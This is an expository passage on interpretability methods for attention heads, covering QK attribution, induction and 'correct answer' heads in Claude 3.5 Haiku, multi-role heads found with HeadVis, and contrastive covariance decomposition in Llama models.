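Patching can show which earlier head influences a query, but not what the query and key have in common. Kamath and colleagues developed QK attribution to find that out. They start with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few features. A feature is a direction that tends to be active on something people can recognise, such as the names of aunts and uncles.

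Write the vector at the attending position as Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ and the vector at the attended position as Σⱼ bⱼvⱼ, where u and v are the features' directions and a and b are their strengths. Leaving out constants and errors, the attention score is

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ (uᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ)

where W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. The score is now a sum with one term for each pair of features, so the pairs can be ranked by size.

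Suppose a question asks when World War II ended, and the options are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The prompt ends with an open bracket, and the model has to predict the letter that comes next. In this invented example, the vectors at the open bracket and at "1945" have two features each, with their strengths in parentheses.

| Feature at the last token | Feature at "1945" | Match | Contribution |
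| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About to answer a multiple-choice question (2) | Correct answer (3) | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| About to answer a multiple-choice question (2) | Year (2) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Open bracket (1) | Correct answer (3) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Open bracket (1) | Year (2) | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Score | | | 3.9 |

At "1776" and "1865", the "correct answer" feature is inactive, so each scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the head could attend only to these three tokens, softmax would give "1945" a weight of about 0.93. The pairs with "year" add the same 0.6 at all three tokens, so they don't favor any of them, and most of the preference for "1945" comes from the first pair.

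A large model has too many heads to examine this way, so Kamath and colleagues first select the ones that matter for the answer. For each connection between a feature at one position and a feature at another, they calculate how much each head contributes. This depends on both the head's attention weight and what its OV circuit writes, so a head with a high weight but nothing relevant to copy isn't selected.

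### Induction heads and "Aunt Sally"

Induction heads, which are also part of GPT-2 small's name circuit, continue a pattern that has already appeared in the text. In "Aunt Sally", they find "Sally" because earlier heads have marked it as an aunt's name.

A head may match on several things at once. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found that a "Mary" feature in the query pairs with a "token after Mary" feature in the key. Separately, features for the names of aunts and uncles pair with each other. Combinations across the two, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", contribute little, so the head uses at least two independent matches.

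The match can be based on sound rather than a repeated word. Luger and colleagues describe a head in the same model that, in a poem, attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The query has a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key has one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. Someone looking at the attention map could easily mistake this for an idle head attending to a line break as a sink.

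QK attribution also confirmed an earlier guess about opposites. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand" (big). Kamath and colleagues found a small set of heads that turn "small" into "large", partly because of an "opposite" feature in the query. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model instead predicted words close in meaning to "small", such as "peu" and "faible".

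### The "correct answer" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "B" to the World War II question, which comes from Kamath and colleagues. As with "Sally", their earlier method traced the answer back only as far as the "B" token in the prompt.

Researchers used QK attribution to find a fairly small group of heads that attend to the right option because a "correct answer" feature is active there. This feature pairs with a query feature that is active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question, and with the constant part of the query, which is the same in every prompt. The heads therefore tend to attend to correct answers in any prompt, and do so more strongly when a multiple-choice answer is due.

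To test this, they suppressed the "correct answer" feature in the keys at option B. When they also added the feature to option A or C, the model's answer moved to that option. This is close to the experiment missing from the table study, because it changes what the heads attend to while leaving the options in the prompt.

The feature that marks 1945 as correct seems to come from information at the question about the end of World War II, together with information at "1945" that ties this year to the end of the war. Kamath and colleagues could not trace it further because their features failed to capture too much of what arrived from other positions.

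### When the options come before the question

The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues that a feature marking the correct option can't be the main mechanism. If the options come before the question, the mask prevents the model from using the question while it processes the options, so it can't mark one as correct. The same problem arises if the question is which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, because whether the first option is correct depends on the second, which comes later.

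Some models still do well with the options first. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct got 98.6% of easy science questions right with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. The post compares the heads with the largest direct effects on the answer in this and two other combinations of model and task. The lists for the two prompt orders were almost identical, and the top heads ranked the same in both.

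This is good evidence that the late heads do the same job in both orders, but weaker evidence about how they choose the option. As the post acknowledges, two different ways of finding the right option could easily feed into the same heads. The post also compares heads only where a model scored at least 90% in both orders, which excludes the cases where a "correct answer" feature might be most needed. In one excluded case, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 91.6% with the question first to 55.2% with the options first.

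The circuit in Chinchilla could work whether the question or the options come first, because its content gatherers attend from the last token, which comes after both. A model could also use both methods. The post finds heads in Llama that attend to the letter of the right option and others that attend to the line break after it. Testing whether the "correct answer" feature appears in Claude 3.5 Haiku when the options come before the question would help settle the issue.

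### Checking whether a banana is yellow

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" to the yes-or-no question "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model reaches these answers in the expected way, by recalling the colour of bananas and comparing it with the colour in the question.

Instead, two groups of heads compare the two words directly, and both can attend from the colour to "banana". In the concordance heads, the pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention score, and the pair "red" and "banana" lowers it. In the discordance heads, these effects are reversed. When a head attends to "banana", its output indicates that the property is plausible if it is a concordance head, or that the statement doesn't fit if it is a discordance head.

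Attention from the colour to "banana" can therefore support either answer, so a map averaged over heads could look much the same for both questions.

Kamath and colleagues tested this on the yellow question by replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling up the output of just one such head also changed the answer.

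Changing "No" to "Yes" with concordance heads took more steering than changing "Yes" to "No" with discordance heads. This may be because several checks have to pass before the model accepts a statement, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

The same heads seem to check simple sums. For "18+5=23?", they compare "23" with "5", using a query feature for numbers five apart. For "18+6=23?", the concordance heads attend less and the discordance heads attend more. As in the banana example, Kamath and colleagues saw no clear sign that the model computed the right answer first.

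### What QK attribution leaves out

QK attribution explains a token's score, but the token's attention weight also depends on the scores of the other tokens. In the invented example, "1945" has a score of 3.9 and a weight of 0.93. If a first token with a score of 5 were added, the weight on "1945" would fall to about 0.25, although its list of feature pairs would not change. The method can list the pairs at every position, including those that lower a score, but Kamath and colleagues still have to search these lists by hand to learn why a head did not attend elsewhere.

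The features also miss part of the residual stream. What they miss goes into an error term, which can't be interpreted and may hide the step of interest, as it did with the source of the "correct answer" feature. Many models add position information inside the attention heads, which the basic method doesn't cover. In "Aunt Sally", for example, the most recent name might have an advantage simply because it is closer.

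To stop the model from repeating "Sally", Kamath and colleagues also had to steer many heads at once, roughly 3% to 10% of the total. When they held the attention of all other heads fixed, they needed to steer fewer than half as many. This suggests that other heads compensate when some stop attending to "Sally", another case of self-repair. The intervention supports the account of what the group of heads matches on, but gives less evidence about what any one head contributes.

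### What the same heads do in ordinary text

Kamath and colleagues label a head by its role in the prompt they are studying, but they don't expect that to be its only role. To check whether a head has other roles, Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, an interactive tool that shows where a head attends across a large sample of text and which features drive its attention. They used it on several heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

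The head that selects the answer to multiple-choice questions is also active in other tasks, and none of the examples on which it was most active was a multiple-choice question. It was also active when the model classified the sentiment of a text or continued a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the key had a feature marking some content as relevant, the query had a feature indicating that the model was about to produce content of that kind, and the head copied the marked content.

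The features differ between these tasks. In the residual stream, "correct answer" is nearly unrelated to the other markers of relevant content, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. Luger and colleagues therefore think the head has one general job, and that answering multiple-choice questions is a special case of it. They are not fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and don't yet have a description precise enough to test on the rest.

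Another head performs three unrelated tasks. Earlier work had identified it as one of the heads that measure the width of a line, by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also joins the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the parts of years, such as "1" and "776". Its queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for these tasks, so the tasks are probably distinct.

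Even the head's attention to years has a limit that the attention maps didn't suggest. When Luger and colleagues tried one year after another in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. The tokenizer splits all years from 1000 to 1999 in the same way, and the feature pairs gave no reason to expect a cutoff.

### The odd city out

The head that attended from "Ivory" to the word "a" was harder to understand. In ordinary text, it often attends between places, people and teams, but Luger and colleagues could not find a rule. They then wrote their own sentences and noticed that the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi and not to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid.

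They then wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said all of them were in one country, although one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the country attended most to the foreign city, compared with 20% expected by chance. In the residual stream, a country is somewhat similar to its own cities, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head's query and key matrices transform the vectors, the similarity is −0.47 for the country's own cities and about zero for cities elsewhere, so the foreign city gets the most attention mainly because the head attends less to the others.

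This also helps explain the attention to "a", where an earlier head had stored a Zambia feature. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with Lusaka, Zambia's capital, reduced the attention weight to 0.10, almost as low as with "Zambia" itself. Luger and colleagues also tried the other 51 African countries and found a median weight of 0.27. That is well above the weight for Zambia, as the rule predicts, but far below the 0.87 for "Ivory Coast", so something else about Ivory Coast must have contributed.

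The rule also fits ordinary text less well than it fits the test sentences. Some examples had nothing to do with places, and in others the head attended between places in the same region, with no odd one out. Luger and colleagues conclude that they have isolated only part of what the head does.

### Naming a head after one task

A name such as "answer-selection head" may accurately describe what a head does on the prompts used to identify it, but it can suggest that the model has a dedicated component for the task. Ablating the head and testing only on the same task cannot correct this impression. If accuracy on MMLU fell, the name would seem right, even though the same ablation might also harm sentiment classification or dialogue. Similarly, one of the "negative name movers" in GPT-2 small turned out to suppress repetition of many kinds of words, not only names.

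The problem is worse for a head with several unrelated functions. Switching off the line-width head would stop it from joining words and years as well as from measuring lines, so a fall in performance on ordinary text could come from losing any of these functions. An intervention to test one function would have to leave the others intact.

A job may also be spread over several heads. Jermyn and colleagues trained replacements for an attention layer, built from features that could each use a combination of the original heads. When they limited each feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. They took this as moderate evidence that attention spreads features across heads. Luger and colleagues suspect this too but have no confirmed example in a real language model.

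For now, it is safer to label a head with both what it does and the kind of text on which it was studied. A label like "attends to the correct letter on MMLU questions with options A to D" is clumsy, but readers can see from it that the result may not hold for numbered options, let alone for ordinary prose.

### Finding features by contrast

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, developed a way to find what a head matches on without a sparse autoencoder. The researcher chooses a property, such as being a fruit, and collects queries that look for it, keys that have it and keys that don't. The method then computes

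ΔC = average of qkᵀ when the key matches − average of qkᵀ when it doesn't

Each qkᵀ is a table containing the product of every number in the query with every number in the key. Suppose queries and keys have two numbers each. In the keys, the first number is 1 for fruits and −1 for animals, and the second is an unrelated property that takes the same values in both groups. If the queries for fruit average (1, 0), the subtraction leaves 2 in the top left corner and 0 everywhere else. The unrelated property cancels out, and the result shows which direction in the query interacts with which direction in the key.

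In real heads, singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, extracts these directions from ΔC and shows how many there are. Lee and colleagues first tested this on small attention heads trained on artificial data, where they knew the answer. The method found the right number of directions when the head had enough dimensions to keep the properties separate, but not when it had too few and the properties overlapped.

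They then studied heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that pick out items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, including fruits and animals, needed only one direction. Swapping the keys' values along these five directions moved attention from, say, a fruit to an animal much more effectively than swapping them along five random directions. But it didn't move all the attention, so the heads must also use something else.

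In another test, which is closer to multiple choice, the prompt states which of nine boxes each item is in, such as jam in box Z, and then asks which box has the jam. A head could find the right box by its order in the list or by the identity of the item. Lee and colleagues found both signals in the same heads, with two or three directions for order and nine or ten for identity. Changing either signal moved some of the attention to another box, and changing both moved most of it. The order signal is much like the "Nth item" feature in Chinchilla, which also explained only part of what that model's heads did.

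The method can also divide a head's scores into a part from order, a part from identity and an unexplained remainder. In one example, order contributed to one wrong box's score and identity contributed to another's. These mistakes might go unnoticed on an attention map, because softmax can shrink them to almost nothing.

Unlike QK attribution, the method only finds properties the researcher thought to look for. Someone studying the line-width head with sentences about line breaks would learn nothing about what it does with years. The interventions also measured where the attention went, not whether the model's answer changed to a different box, so they explain the heads' attention but don't show that the answer depended on it.
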